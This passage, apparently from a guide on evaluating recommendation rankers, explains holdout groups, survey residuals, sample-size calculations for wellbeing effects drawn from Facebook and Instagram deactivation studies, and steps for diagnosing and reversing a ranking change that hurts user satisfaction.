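A growing residual shows that predictions no longer match answers, but not why. An election or a new kind of video could change people's answers under any ranker. To separate these effects from those of the new ranking objective, the platform can keep a random group of users on the old objective for months and survey both groups. If the mean residual falls to −0.04 with the new objective and −0.03 with the old one, most of the problem comes from something other than the new objective.

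The platform should keep training the comparison group's ranker on recent data. If the platform froze it, the new system might look better only because it had been trained on data about newer videos. In Google's month-long test, Christakopoulou and colleagues trained the model continuously, with new interactions entering its training data in under 24 hours. A test like this compares two objectives as a platform would use them.

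Comparison groups are usually small, so they need more surveys per person. Suppose 1% of users are in the comparison group and the platform gets 10,000 answers a week. If it surveys everyone at the same rate, only 100 answers come from the comparison group, and the difference in mean residuals has a standard error of 4 points. If the comparison group provides 1,000 of the 10,000 answers, the standard error falls to 1.3 points. But frequent surveys may annoy people and change their answers, so the platform should survey some users of the new ranker equally often and compare the comparison group with them.

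### Measuring wellbeing

Wellbeing is harder to measure because the likely effects are small. To detect a difference of $d$ standard deviations with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real, an experiment with two equal groups needs

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people in each. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For $d=0.04$, this gives about 9,800 people per group, or 490,000 invitations per group at a response rate of 2%.

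Experiments that pay people to leave a platform suggest how large the effects might be. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned people to deactivate Facebook. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) reported two much larger experiments run before the 2020 US election, one on Facebook and one on Instagram. In each, one group left the platform for six weeks, and the control group left for only the first of those weeks. The outcome was an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The table adds the number of people a simple two-group test would need to detect each effect.

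| Change | Effect in standard deviations | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook | 0.060 | 4,400 |
| Leaving Instagram | 0.041 | 9,300 |
| A ranking change with a tenth of the Facebook effect | 0.006 | 436,000 |

Both measured effects are small. If the index is normally distributed, a random person who left Facebook for six weeks would feel better than a random person in the control group about 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% if leaving made no difference.

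Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being* reports that the two experiments had over 35,000 participants in total. It says leaving Facebook was 15% as effective as the average psychological intervention and leaving Instagram was 22% as effective. These figures are probably reversed, because Facebook had the larger effect. If they are swapped, both results imply that the average intervention has an effect of about 0.27 standard deviations.

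Averages can also hide larger effects in some groups. Exploratory analysis suggests that the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. If women under 25 were a quarter of the Instagram participants and nobody else benefited, the effect on them would be about 0.16 standard deviations, and a test on them alone would need only about 580 people per experimental group. The researchers found these patterns after looking at several groups, so a platform should confirm them in a new experiment before relying on them.

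Deactivation is also an imperfect guide to the effects of ranking changes. Most ranking changes alter people's lives much less than leaving a platform does, so their effects will usually be smaller. But some could be larger, because leaving removes a platform's benefits along with its harms, whereas a better ranking could remove some of the harms while people keep in touch with their friends.

A platform can survey fewer people by asking the same people before and after the change. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first cuts the required sample by about half. Even so, the last row of the table would need over 200,000 people per group, so most ranking teams will have to judge individual changes by narrower questions and save wellbeing surveys for large changes or long comparisons.

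### When the residual grows

Some alarms will be false. If a platform checks the mean residual every week and reacts whenever it is significant at the 5% level, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the model is fine. Requiring three standard errors lowers this to about 13%. The platform then needs about 1,500 answers a week to have an 80% chance of catching a residual of −0.04 in any one week. After a real alarm, it can proceed as follows:

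1. Check the survey itself. A new position for the question, a translation error or a change in who answers can all move the residual without any change in satisfaction.

2. Locate the error. The mean residual is $\sum_k s_k r_k$, where $s_k$ is the share of views in category $k$ and $r_k$ is the mean residual there. Categories can include the type of video, the age of the creator's account, the user's country and the size of the prediction. In the teaser example, $r_k$ stayed at −0.20 and $s_k$ rose from 1% to 20%, so the ranker had moved towards an old error. If $r_k$ had changed instead, the likelier causes would be new videos or new tastes. With 50 categories, two or three will look significant by chance, so the platform should find the suspects with half of the answers and test them on the other half.

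3. Collect new answers about the suspect category, choosing views at random within it. About 310 answers would show the residual for teasers to within 5 points. A random sample of all views would need about 1,550 answers to include that many about teasers.

4. Correct or retrain the model. If every prediction is 4 points too high, subtracting 4 points fixes the estimate but leaves the order of the videos unchanged, so users gain nothing unless the ranker uses a threshold or combines the prediction with other scores. If the error is limited to teasers, the model needs an input that identifies them, and the platform should retrain it on some of the new answers and test it on the rest. Until that works, the platform can limit how many teasers it shows.

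5. Reverse the change if users are worse off. This depends on estimated satisfaction, since a change can have a large residual and still help. If predictions rise by 6 points and the residual falls by 4, satisfaction is up by 2 and the platform can keep the new ranker while it retrains the model. If the residual falls by 8, satisfaction is down by 2 and the old ranker was better.

Confirming a 2-point loss takes thousands of answers, so the platform should decide before launch how large a loss, and how much evidence, would make it return to the old ranker. It can use the new ranker for fewer users while it waits for the answers. It also needs to keep surveying after switching back, because creators may have made more teasers while the new ranker rewarded them, and those videos will still be among the candidates.
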